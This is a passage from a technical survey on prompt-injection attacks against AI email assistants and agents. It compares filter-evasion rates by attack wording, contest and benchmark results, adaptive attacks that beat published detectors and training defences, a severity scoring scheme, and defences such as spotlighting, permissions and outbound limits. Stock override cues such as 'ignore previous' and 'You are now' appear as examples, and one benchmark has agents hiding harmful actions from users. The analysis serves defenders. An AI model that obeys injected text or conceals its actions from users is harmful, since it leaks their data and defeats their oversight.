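*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) compares how often different wordings get past filters on raw text. Wang wrote 25 attack prompts in each of ten categories and ran them through three simulated filters for an email assistant. The keyword filter checks for phrases such as "ignore previous". The pattern filter also checks for role-play cues, encoded-looking strings and text unrelated to email. The intent filter adds checks for other tasks, manipulative language, fiction and instructions wrapped in data formats.

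The figures are the share of prompts that passed each filter.

| Category | Keyword filter | Pattern filter | Intent filter | Name in the seven-class list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.76 | Encoding evasion |
| Payload splitting | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 | Encoding evasion |
| Flattery or reward | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.48 | Social engineering |
| Emotional appeal | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Social engineering |
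| False "task complete" signal | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.32 | Tag spoofing |
| Threat | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | Social engineering |
| Fiction | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 | None |
| Direct override | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | None |
| Instruction in a data format | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | Boundary spoofing or encoding evasion |
| Role impersonation | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.12 | None |

The last column is an approximate match. "Role impersonation" here means giving the model a new persona, not forging a system or user tag, so the 0.12 doesn't measure tag spoofing. Role-impersonation prompts easily got past the keyword filter but not the others, probably because they rely on recognisable openings such as "You are now". Emotional appeals did equally well against the keyword and pattern filters, which fits the view that persuasion has few structural signs.

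In this test, a prompt counted as a success if it passed the filter. No language model had to decode or obey it, and with no filter every category scored 1.00. Obfuscation's 0.76 therefore measures only how often the filter missed the attack, the first of the three things that encoding evasion needs.

Each category has 25 prompts, so one prompt changes a rate by 0.04. The gap between obfuscation and role impersonation is too large to be chance, but payload splitting, flattery and emotional appeals are only one prompt apart. Wang describes the intent filter as the pattern filter with more checks added, yet it let through one more obfuscated prompt than the pattern filter did. Adding checks should never let more prompts through, so the filters may not work exactly as described.

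Wang's most striking figure, a 97.6% success rate for obfuscation combined with an emotional appeal, did not come from running combined prompts. Wang calculated it with the formula

P(A and B combined) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)·P(B) + bonus.

The rates of 0.76 and 0.44 give 0.866, and a bonus of 0.11 for complementary methods brings the total to 0.976. Without the bonus, the formula gives the chance that at least one of two separate prompts passes. A single prompt that combines both methods has to avoid both sets of warning signs. If those signs were independent, its chance of passing would be 0.76 × 0.44, or about 33%. Attackers may still gain by combining methods, since encoding can hide the emotional wording too, but this calculation is not evidence that they do.

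### What attackers did against live defences

The LLMail-Inject contest provides better evidence, because its attackers had to get past working defences and make a real model call a tool. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 submissions. They knew which defences were in place, learned after each attempt which steps had worked, and faced no penalty for failure.

The table gives the share of templates, from the contest's first phase and from benchmarks, in which Damianakis and Psounis found each construction.

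| Construction | Contest templates | Benchmark templates |
|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing (tags and boundaries) | 76% | 35% |
| Obfuscation | 69% | 5% |
| Social engineering | 67% | 29% |
| Scenario framing | 4% | 14% |

These figures cover attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded. Defenders can still use them to choose test cases, because tuning a detector on the benchmark templates would expose it to very little obfuscation.

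Abdelnabi and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of all submissions in the first phase of LLMail-Inject reached the assistant, escaped detection and got it to send the right message to the right address. Damianakis and Psounis put the success rate at about 2% of distinct submissions, though their figure includes a second contest.

Attackers also faced a trade-off between evading detection and getting the model to comply. The assistant called the mail tool in about 19% of the submissions that a defence detected, but in only 4% of those that went undetected. An attack subtle enough to pass a detector may be too subtle for the model to follow. Some of the gap exists because participants also sent harmless text to see how the defences reacted.

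Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran each check on every attack that had triggered the mail tool. They measured false alarms separately, on 1,000 emails from a public archive of the energy company Enron.

| Check | Caught, first phase | Caught, second phase | False alarms | Average attempts before a team's first success, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60–68% | 43–49% | 0% | 89 |
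| Activations (TaskTracker) | 76–95% | 90–99.8% | 4–6% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5% | 506 |

The ranges cover different versions of a check. The attempts column counts only teams that eventually succeeded, and the numbers varied widely between teams.

The text classifier, a commercial product from Microsoft, did worst because ordinary work emails are full of instructions such as "please send the report". One successful attack read like a note from a stressed colleague asking for a forgotten confirmation email. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that detectors should check whom an instruction addresses, whether the action suits the current task, and whether the user asked for it. A detector can't determine the last two from the email's text alone.

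The judge caught far more attacks, but if 1 in 100,000 emails were hostile, at a 5% false-alarm rate it would flag about 5,000 harmless emails for every real attack. Its 99.4% detection rate may also overstate its performance, because the test included attacks that people had written to beat other defences. Ji and colleagues designed an attack on such checking models that raised the attack success rate against some defences nearly fivefold.

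Combining checks raised the share of attacks caught in the first phase to 99.8%, but doubled the judge's false-alarm rate to 10%. In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. That result can't be attributed to detection alone, because the organisers had changed several things by then, including the system prompt and the removal of special tokens.

### When researchers try to break a defence

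A defence that passes one test may still fail against a better-equipped attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Earlier, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

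Four of the twelve defences were detectors that classify text. The automated attack got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary notes or company procedures, with no open attempt to override the user. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the detectors could not flag such text without raising many more false alarms.

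Their automated attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant normally can't, so 90% is a poor estimate of everyday risk. But the team also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who had less feedback and still beat every defence they faced. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more detectors didn't solve the problem either. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. The two results are compatible, because the failure of a limited number of people over five weeks shows that an attack is difficult but doesn't prove it impossible.

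A defence can also lower the attack success rate without closing off many kinds of attack. He et al. tested this with ASPIRE, an automated system from Google that looks for new ways to attack an agent. ASPIRE keeps a map of how outside text might reach each of the agent's tools and updates it after every test. It counts each distinct combination of a consequence, an injection method and a place to put the text as one vulnerability if at least one test of that combination succeeds.

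He and colleagues ran ASPIRE against an agent using Gemini 3.7 Flash, with no added defence and then with spotlighting, PI-Guard or MELON. PI-Guard is a text classifier, and MELON runs the agent again without the user's request to see whether it makes the same tool calls.

| Defence | Distinct vulnerabilities | Reduction | Attack success on AgentDojo | Attack success on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
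| None | 96 | | 52% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 89 | 7% | 46% | 36% |
| PI-Guard | 84 | 13% | 42% | 30% |
| MELON | 78 | 19% | 51% | 31% |

All six injection methods that worked on the undefended agent still worked against each defence. PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON removed the most vulnerabilities, even though it barely changed the success rate on AgentDojo.

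These counts come from separate searches of limited length, so a search may have missed some vulnerabilities. ASPIRE writes both the user's request and the injection, so it can choose a request that leads the agent to the planted text. An outside attacker would have to wait for the user to ask something suitable. He and colleagues also tried three other automated attackers on the same model: two published earlier, which kept the user's task fixed, and a free-form one that they built for comparison. None succeeded more than 0.7% of the time, so testing with only those three would have made the agent seem nearly immune.

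### What detection is still good for

Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. Detectors also make skilled attackers work harder. In LLMail-Inject, successful teams needed nearly six times as many attempts against the judge as against the text classifier.

Extra attempts help the defender most if the software connects alerts from the same source. Suppose 1 sender in 100,000 is hostile, and the detector still flags 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless emails. A sender with one flagged email is almost certainly harmless. If the detector flags three in a row, and its errors are independent, the chance that the sender is hostile rises to about 90%. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because an honest colleague who often sends code may trigger the same false alarm every time. An attacker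 can also change addresses.

Applying the detector only where harm is possible also makes its alerts more useful. Suppose only 200 of 100,000 emails lead the assistant to propose sending a file to a new address, and the one attack is among them. The detector would raise about two false alarms instead of 1,000, and about a third of its alerts would be right. This assumes the detector works as well on those 200 emails as on the rest, which may be optimistic because honest requests for files resemble the attack more closely than newsletters do.

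The response to an alert should also allow for false alarms. Deleting every flagged email would lose about 1,000 genuine messages for each attack stopped. If the assistant instead summarises a flagged email but can't send anything until the user approves, a false alarm delays the user by a few seconds. Keeping a record of flagged text is even less of a burden. If an attack succeeds, the company can search that record for the same wording in other mailboxes.

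## Ranking the classes by severity and detectability

A detector's results show how often it misses attacks, but not how much harm each miss does. Suppose an outsider's email claims to come from the user's manager and asks for the meeting notes. If the assistant can only read the inbox, the worst result is a misleading summary. If it can also open files and send mail, it could send the notes to the outsider. Both cases are social engineering with the same email, so the class of attack alone doesn't determine severity.

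Each axis determines a different part of the severity. Delivery determines exposure, which is how many attackers can get text to the agent. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a prompt injection typically requires only that the attacker supply input or publish something the agent will read, while an attack on memory requires an agent whose memory can be changed. Construction affects how likely checks are to miss the text and how likely the model is to follow it. Consequence determines the impact.

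If all of these were known, the expected harm in a year would be

expected harm = N × m × c × I.

N is the number of attacks that arrive, m is the share of them that the checks miss, c is the share of missed attacks that the model follows, and I is the average loss from each attack it follows. The name of a class describes at most one axis, so you can't work out the product N × m × c × I from the name alone.

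### A simple severity score

Nobody publishes N for private mailboxes, and c varies with the model. A team can still rate each part roughly on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (E) | No attacker can reach the agent | Only the account holder can | A limited group can, such as employees | Any outsider can |
| Compliance (C) | No attack is known to work | Under 10% work in tests | 10% to 40% work | Over 40% work |
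| Harm (H) | None | A wrong answer or wasted time | Lost money or private data | Control of an account or machine, or danger to people |
| Irreversibility (R) | Undone at once | Undone within a day | Only partly undone | Can't be undone |
| People affected (P) | None | One | A group, such as a team | Many, or several organisations |

The score is

severity = min(E, C) × (H + R + P),

or 0 if H is 0. It uses the smaller of E and C because an attack has to reach the model and also persuade it. Scores up to 9 are low, 10 to 18 medium, and 19 to 27 high.

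In the email assistant, anyone who knows the address can send an attack, so E is 3. Leaking the notes exposes private data (2), can't be undone once the email is sent (3), and affects everyone at the meeting (2), so the impact is 7. The severity is therefore 7, 14 or 21, depending on how often the model complies.

The score excludes m because detectability has a separate column in the ranking below, and including m here would count detectability twice. The scales and cut-offs are judgements, so a score of 14 is worse than 7 but not necessarily twice as bad.

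### Comparison with CVSS and AIVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual system for rating software flaws, scores them from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what privileges and user actions it needs, and how it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 rates the effects on the flawed system and on other systems separately. CVSS works well for a particular flaw in a particular product, such as EchoLeak, but is little help in comparing one attack wording with another.

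The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from OWASP, starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score B and raises it for agents. In version 0.8 the formula is

AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T] × M.

F is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, memory and access to tools, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

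Suppose the leak of the notes has a base score of 7.0. The email assistant might get full marks for autonomy, control by natural language and unpredictability, and half marks for tools, context, opacity and memory within a session, so F = 5. With a working demonstration and no mitigation, the score is 7 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 8.5 after rounding. Strong mitigation lowers it to 5.7.

All ten AIVSS factors describe the agent, so a forged tag and a false claim of authority get the same increase in score. AIVSS can help a company compare two agents, but it can't rank the attack constructions used against one agent. Neither its factors nor the CVSS base score measures whether someone can undo the harm or how many people it affects.

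AIVSS also distinguishes poorly between serious cases. In eight of OWASP's worked examples, the base scores range from 5.8 to 9.4, but the final scores range only from 8.9 to 10.0. Seven of the eight are rated "critical", and OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent. It also warns against averaging scores, because they rank cases without measuring how far apart they are. This is also true of the simpler score above, so it shouldn't be averaged either.

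When most of the score comes from the agent factors, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by removing tools or adding human oversight, because fixing the underlying flaw would barely change the risk.

### What AutoPI measured

The hardest part to rate is compliance. An ideal test would try every construction equally often on the same tasks. The nearest thing to a broad test is *AutoPI*, which Damianakis and Psounis published in November 2026. For each AgentDojo scenario, a pairing of a user task with an attacker's goal, it works like this:

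1. It tries AgentDojo's "important message" template.
2. If that fails, a language model writes one short injection for each of 132 sub-techniques in PIAtlas.
3. For each injection that fails, a judge model reads what the agent did and gives a reason for the failure. The writer then produces up to three variants in the same style.
4. The search stops at the first success, or after 529 attempts.

The attacker knows the user's task and sees the agent's tool calls. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant can normally do neither, so the results favour the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis ran 946 scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, and 97 on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They also ran other attackers, including PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies beforehand, and the trained attacker of Yin and colleagues.

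The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, and how many of the six PIAtlas classes appeared among the successes.

| Attacker | Qwen3.6-35B | Classes | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, one attempt | 10.4% | 3 | 4.1% | 3 |
| AutoPI, one injection per sub-technique | 24.4% | 6 | 5.2% | 3 |
| AutoPI, full search | 42.9% | 6 | 6.2% | 5 |
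| AutoPI, only rewriting the template | 68.2% | 5 | 6.2% | 3 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 5.2% | 2 |
| Yin and colleagues' attacker | 84.1% | 6 | 5.2% | 4 |

For the success rates on Qwen, each attacker could use no more compute than AutoPI's full search. The class counts for PIMiner and the trained attacker come from longer runs.

Qwen would look fairly safe if tested only with the fixed template, but the full search broke about four times as many scenarios. Even the full search was far from the worst case, since rewriting the template broke more scenarios than it did, and the trained attacker broke about twice as many.

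On Haiku, the fixed template broke four scenarios and the full search broke six. The model therefore mattered more than the attacker, at least for these two models. A team can't apply one model's compliance score to another model.

### Why coverage is not a success rate

The full search found successful attacks against Qwen using all six classes and 78 of the 132 sub-techniques. This is good evidence that a defence for Qwen can't safely ignore any class. It doesn't show that the classes work equally well, because a class counts as covered if it appears in just one successful attack.

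The order of the search also affects how many successes each class gets. Suppose two classes would each break the same 40 scenarios out of 100. If the search tries one class first and stops whenever it succeeds, that class gets 40 successes and the other gets none. AutoPI tries most kinds of structural spoofing early and obfuscation near the end. The 54 sub-techniques without a success may have none only because other techniques were tried before them.

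Calculating a class's success rate also requires the number of failed injections in that class, but Damianakis and Psounis had a model label only the successful ones. An injection can have several labels, and it often differs from what the writer was asked to produce. Of the labelled successes from step 2 on Qwen, only 73% contained the intended sub-technique and 85% the intended class. On Haiku, each attacker had only four to six successes, so one more success could add several classes to an attacker's count.

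*AutoPI* reports one separate result for a narrow group of constructions, forged conversation turns, which Google tested on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other constructions have no figure from the same scenarios and number of attempts. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that future evaluations report results by class.

### Votes and incidents in the OWASP ranking

Records of real incidents also give some evidence of likelihood, alongside laboratory tests. For its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, OWASP (2026) checked practitioners' votes against such records. The project collected 7,714 incidents, mostly from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the votes.

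Prompt injection ranked first, as it had in the previous edition. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) ranks it twelfth by incidents alone, which would leave it out of the top ten.

OWASP attributes the gap to defensive effort: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and treats the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

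Defences could be keeping the number of incidents low, but the incident data can't confirm it. The number could also be low because few criminals have tried, and Proofpoint had not yet seen them use hidden-text email attacks regularly. To tell these explanations apart, OWASP would need to know how many attacks the defences stopped. Many defences also fail against attackers who adapt, which is a reason to doubt that they explain the low number.

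Rock Lambros, who worked on the list and wrote the RockCyber article, gives a different explanation. Vulnerability databases record specific flaws in specific versions of a product, but an injection often has no version number or patch, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken. If he is right, the databases would undercount injections however well companies defended themselves.

The categories may add to the problem because they mix causes with consequences. The list has separate categories for prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a system more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs. If an injected email makes an assistant leak the notes, all three could apply. A database entry that mentions only the leak would make disclosure look more common and injection less common.

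RockCyber reports the agreement between the vote and the incidents as a Cohen's kappa of 0.20. Kappa compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement expected by chance pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data fit anything from no agreement to moderate agreement. The size of the vote is also unclear, because Lambros describes a survey of about 29 practitioners while Invicti refers to the judgement of hundreds.

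The ranking supports treating injection as a serious concern, but does not show how likely a forged tag or a false claim of authority is. It better supports limiting what agents can do. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and in OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk for which the vote and the incidents match most clearly.

### The seven classes in the email assistant

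The best available figures for compliance come from different tests, so the scores in this table are rough judgements.

| Construction | Closest figure | C |
|---|---|---|
| Tag spoofing | 32% average success for a single request in the model's own chat template | 2 |
| Boundary spoofing | 49% success for false data against GPT-5.2 | 3 |
| Encoding evasion | At most 1.1% compliance with invisible text, without hints or a code tool | 1 |
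| Social engineering | 43% of scenarios broken on the first attempt against Qwen3.6-35B | 3 |

The last figure is for Yin and colleagues' attacker, which nearly always claims authority but combines that claim with other constructions. The encoding figure comes from older models and may be too low for Base64, which a model can often read without help.

The ranking assumes that the assistant has its three tools, sends mail without asking, has no added defences, and uses a model that follows injections about as often as these figures suggest. The ratings in both columns are judgements. Classes with a higher severity score come first, and where scores are equal, the class that is harder to detect comes first.

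| Rank | Class | Severity | Detectability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boundary spoofing | High (21) | Low | A forged email may contain no instruction, and the resulting action matches the user's request |
| 2 | Social engineering | High (21) | Low in text, moderate at the tool call | It reads like business mail, though a new recipient may stand out |
| 3 | Indirect injection | High (21) | Moderate | Any outsider can send it, in any wording |
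| 4 | Execution escalation | High (21) | High at the tool call | The software can see the file and the address before it sends the mail |
| 5 | Tag spoofing | Medium (14) | High for exact markers, low for claims in prose | It often helps an attacker, but software can find the standard markers |
| 6 | Encoding evasion | Low (7) | High for standard encodings | The assistant has no code tool to help it decode the text |
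| 7 | Direct injection | Low (3) | Moderate | The mailbox's owner can already open and send the notes |

Direct injection scores 1 for exposure, 2 for compliance and 1 for each part of the impact. At worst, the owner gets the assistant to break one of the operator's minor rules.

Indirect injection and execution escalation are as severe as the two classes above them because an attacker can build the attack in whichever way works best. One email could belong to ranks 2, 3 and 4 at once, so adding their scores would count the same harm three times.

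The order depends on the cut-offs and the model. If a compliance score of 3 began at 30% instead of 40%, tag spoofing would also score 21. On a model as resistant as Claude Haiku 5.5, most injected instructions would get a compliance score of 1. Boundary spoofing might still get a 3, since GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all of AgentDojo's ordinary injections but accepted about half of the false data.

### Changing one assumption

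Suppose the company shares the assistant among a team and lets it open files that some of the team aren't allowed to read. An employee could use direct injection to get the notes of a confidential meeting. Exposure rises from 1 to 2, because a limited group can attack, and impact rises from 3 to 7. Severity becomes 2 × 7 = 14, the same as for tag spoofing, and neither class is clearly harder to detect.

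| Class | Rank with one owner | Rank when shared |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary spoofing | 1 | 1 |
| Social engineering | 2 | 2 |
| Indirect injection | 3 | 3 |
| Execution escalation | 4 | 4 |
| Tag spoofing | 5 | Joint 5 |
| Direct injection | 7 | Joint 5 |
| Encoding evasion | 6 | 7 |

Direct injection moves up although the model and the attacks haven't changed.

### When low detectability should raise priority

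Detectability affects expected harm through m, the share of attacks that the checks miss, so its effect depends on how much harm each missed attack does. In an invented example, 100 attacks of each of two kinds arrive, and the model follows every one that the checks miss. Each attack of the first kind spoils a summary, which does 1 unit of harm. The checks catch none of these, so the total harm is 100 units. Each attack of the second kind leaks a file, which does 1,000 units of harm. The checks catch 80% of these, and the remaining 20 do 20,000 units of harm in total.

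It is better to rank these attacks by severity, and to use detectability to order the classes within a band only where the harm is material (a harm score of at least 2 on the scale above). Ranking by detectability alone would lead a team to work on the spoiled summaries first.

If the company removed the tools for opening files and sending mail, social engineering would be just as hard to detect, but a successful attack could do little more than give one user a wrong answer, which would usually take some time to correct. Each part of the impact would then score 1, so the severity of social engineering would fall from 21 to 9, and a better detector for persuasive emails would no longer be urgent.

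The harm score has to reflect the furthest consequence an attack could have. If the assistant had a memory, a small false entry could misdirect the notes weeks later. A wrong summary can do serious harm if the user acts on it, for example by sending a supplier's payment to a false account number.

When a class of attack gets higher priority because its harm is material and detection is weak, defenders can respond by limiting what the agent can reach, without needing a better detector. RockCyber recommends this because it helps whether injection is really the first risk or the twelfth. For boundary spoofing and social engineering in the email assistant, the company could start by restricting which files the mail tool can send and to whom.

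## What each defensive layer stops and what it costs

Some defences try to stop the model from following an attacker's email, while others, such as a restriction on the mail tool, work even if the model follows it. In the formula for expected harm, N × m × c × I, detectors lower m, the share of attacks that the checks miss. Marking untrusted text and training the model lower c, the share of missed attacks that the model follows. Permissions, outbound limits, sandboxes, confirmation and designs in which the agent plans before reading any email lower I, the loss from each attack the model follows.

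### Marking untrusted text

Marking shows the model which part of its context is data. A simple version, called sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the email, so the attacker's text isn't the last thing the model reads.

Microsoft's spotlighting changes the untrusted text in one of three ways. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the email. Datamarking puts a symbol between words, so that "Thanks for this morning" becomes "Thanks^for^this^morning", and the system prompt states that text with this symbol is only data. A forged closing tag doesn't help the attacker much, because the words after it still have the symbol. Encoding converts the whole email to a form such as Base64, with an instruction to the model to decode it but not obey it.

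Developers can add spotlighting without access to the model's internals or an extra model call. Datamarking can damage links and quotations that the model copies, and encoding works only with a model that decodes reliably. Spotlighting can help against any attack construction that arrives in outside text, and most directly against forged boundaries. It doesn't help against direct injection, because the attacker's text is the user's own message.

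The evidence for spotlighting is weak. In the ASPIRE test, it only slightly lowered attack success on AgentDojo. *AutoPI* notes that both spotlighting and sandwiching failed against at least 95% of attacks when Nasr and colleagues adapted the attacks to those defences. Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

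Structured queries combine marking with training. The software puts the developer's instruction and the data in separate slots, and removes from the data anything that looks like a slot marker. The model is trained on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct response is to ignore it. This is the closest language models have come to a parameterised query, but the separation still depends on what the model has learned.

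### Training the model to ignore injections

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to follow the order of authority that its maker has published. Developers automatically generate conversations in which a low-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher one. If the user wants a summary and an email contains a request for the meeting notes, the correct answer is the summary the model would have written without that request. According to Ji and colleagues, the model should ignore low-ranked instructions only when they conflict with higher ones.

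SecAlign trains on pairs of responses. Each example has an input x that contains an injection, a desirable response y⁺ that does the user's task, and an undesirable response y⁻ that follows the injection. For the email assistant, y⁺ might be a summary and y⁻ a tool call that opens the notes. A standard method called direct preference optimisation then minimises

L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ).

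Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to response y, and π₀ is the same probability before training. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely and y⁻ less likely than before training.

SecAlign's developers trained it on only two simple types of attack and reported that it also resisted stronger ones. But its successor, the open-weight model Meta SecAlign, was among the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke at least 95% of the time.

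Training a model on more attacks can make it more vulnerable to unseen ones if the training attacks are too similar. *AutoPI* cites an experiment that added machine-written attacks to a model's training. The attacks clustered on two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-Red, the model it uses to generate attacks. When GPT-Red trained against a single defender, it settled on a narrow set of strategies, so OpenAI requires it to vary its style.

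Training can reduce the success of any attack construction, including direct injection, but it does less against false data that contains no instruction. It adds no rules or prompts that get in the user's way, but the model may become less useful by learning to ignore instructions the user wants it to follow, such as those in a project's README file. Most companies that deploy agents can't do this training themselves, so they have to choose a model that already has it.

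### The shared test and the vendors' results

A company choosing a model needs results it can compare. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, or IPI Arena, was a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 involved ordinary tools, 15 involved coding and 8 involved controlling a computer screen.

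Each scenario starts partway through a conversation. The attacker sees the conversation so far, knows exactly which action to aim for and controls one piece of text in something the agent reads. The agent then has one turn, in which it can make several tool calls. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails. The attacker has to use a marketing email to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

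In most scenarios, the attacker also has to keep the user from finding out. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model scores from 0 to 10 how well the agent's reply hides it. The need for secrecy makes the test harder for the attacker but more realistic, since few users read the record of tool calls. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models.

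Gray Swan turns attacks from its contests into a benchmark and updates it as new contests finish. The version in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that were chosen because they worked on several models. The benchmark measures the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The table compares the system card's results with others that vendors and Gray Swan have published.

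| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Trained attacker, coding | 200 per scenario | 57% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixed attacks, web browser | 10 per scenario | 2.6% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average per attempt | 2.87% |
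| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google's adaptive attacker, forged turns only | 150 per scenario | 64% of scenarios |

The OpenAI figure comes from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, which also reports a score of 99.99% against direct injection. OpenAI says the later GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Gemini 4 Argon figure comes from *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an iAfrica article on the tracker Gray Swan launched in December 2026. On the same test, where lower scores are better, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind, while Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 94.3%. A company that hosts an open-weight model itself may therefore start with far less protection.

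These rows can't form a single ranking because the same model's results vary with the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own indirect tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against it 20.0% of the time on an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% on that version, but 4.8% after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed how it ran its models by then, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

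The attack success rate also depends on the type of task. On the newer benchmark, Fable 5.1's rate at 15 attempts is 1.0% overall, with 4.1% for controlling a screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for ordinary tools, the category closest to the email assistant. However, the benchmark uses fixed attacks, and Anthropic warns that such tests can give a false sense of security.

The coding row shows how much a stronger attacker can change the results. Gray Swan trained that attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, which few real attackers could do. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with probes, detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The probes cut the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts.

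In that test without probes, all of the successful attacks came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers in place of Fable 5.1 when Anthropic's classifiers suspect a dangerous cybersecurity request. It answered about 64% of requests. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 and followed none of the injections. The injections in those requests may have been easier to resist, but the result shows that a safeguard against one risk can weaken protection against another. Anyone testing an agent should test the whole product, including any model it falls back on.

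### Narrow permissions

A permission is a rule that ordinary software checks before a tool runs. The email assistant might be allowed to open one folder instead of the whole file store, or to reply to messages but not start new ones. The check doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text, so it works equally well against forged tags, Base64 and a false claim of authority. It also works against direct injection, because a limit on refunds applies no matter what the customer says.

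Permissions fail when an attack needs only actions that they allow. Ji and colleagues found published defences that were imprecise about either which tools the agent could use or what inputs it could give them. When they disguised injections as steps in the user's task, attacks against some defences succeeded up to four times as often.

*AutoPI* gives the clearest measure of both the benefits and the drawbacks. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on Qwen3.6-35B and retried them unchanged with one of three defences in place. Progent applies written rules to tool calls, DRIFT derives rules for each task and checks any departure from them, and ROPE enforces rules based on where data came from. On the 351 scenarios that all three support, 7.7% of the injections worked again with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. An attacker who rewrote the injections for each defence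 would probably succeed more often.

The defences reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. That is a large loss for a general assistant, whose designer can't predict every legitimate request. A narrow agent should lose less, because a short list of rules can cover most of what it does.

### Limits on where data can go

An outbound limit restricts the destinations an agent can reach. For the email assistant, the mail tool could send the meeting notes only to attendees or to addresses the user has typed. This removes external communication, one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, for the data that matters most.

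The limit has to cover every way data can leave the application, including images, links and network connections as well as email. The application also has to check whether approved destinations forward data elsewhere. EchoLeak, for example, got data out through an image address and an approved Microsoft service.

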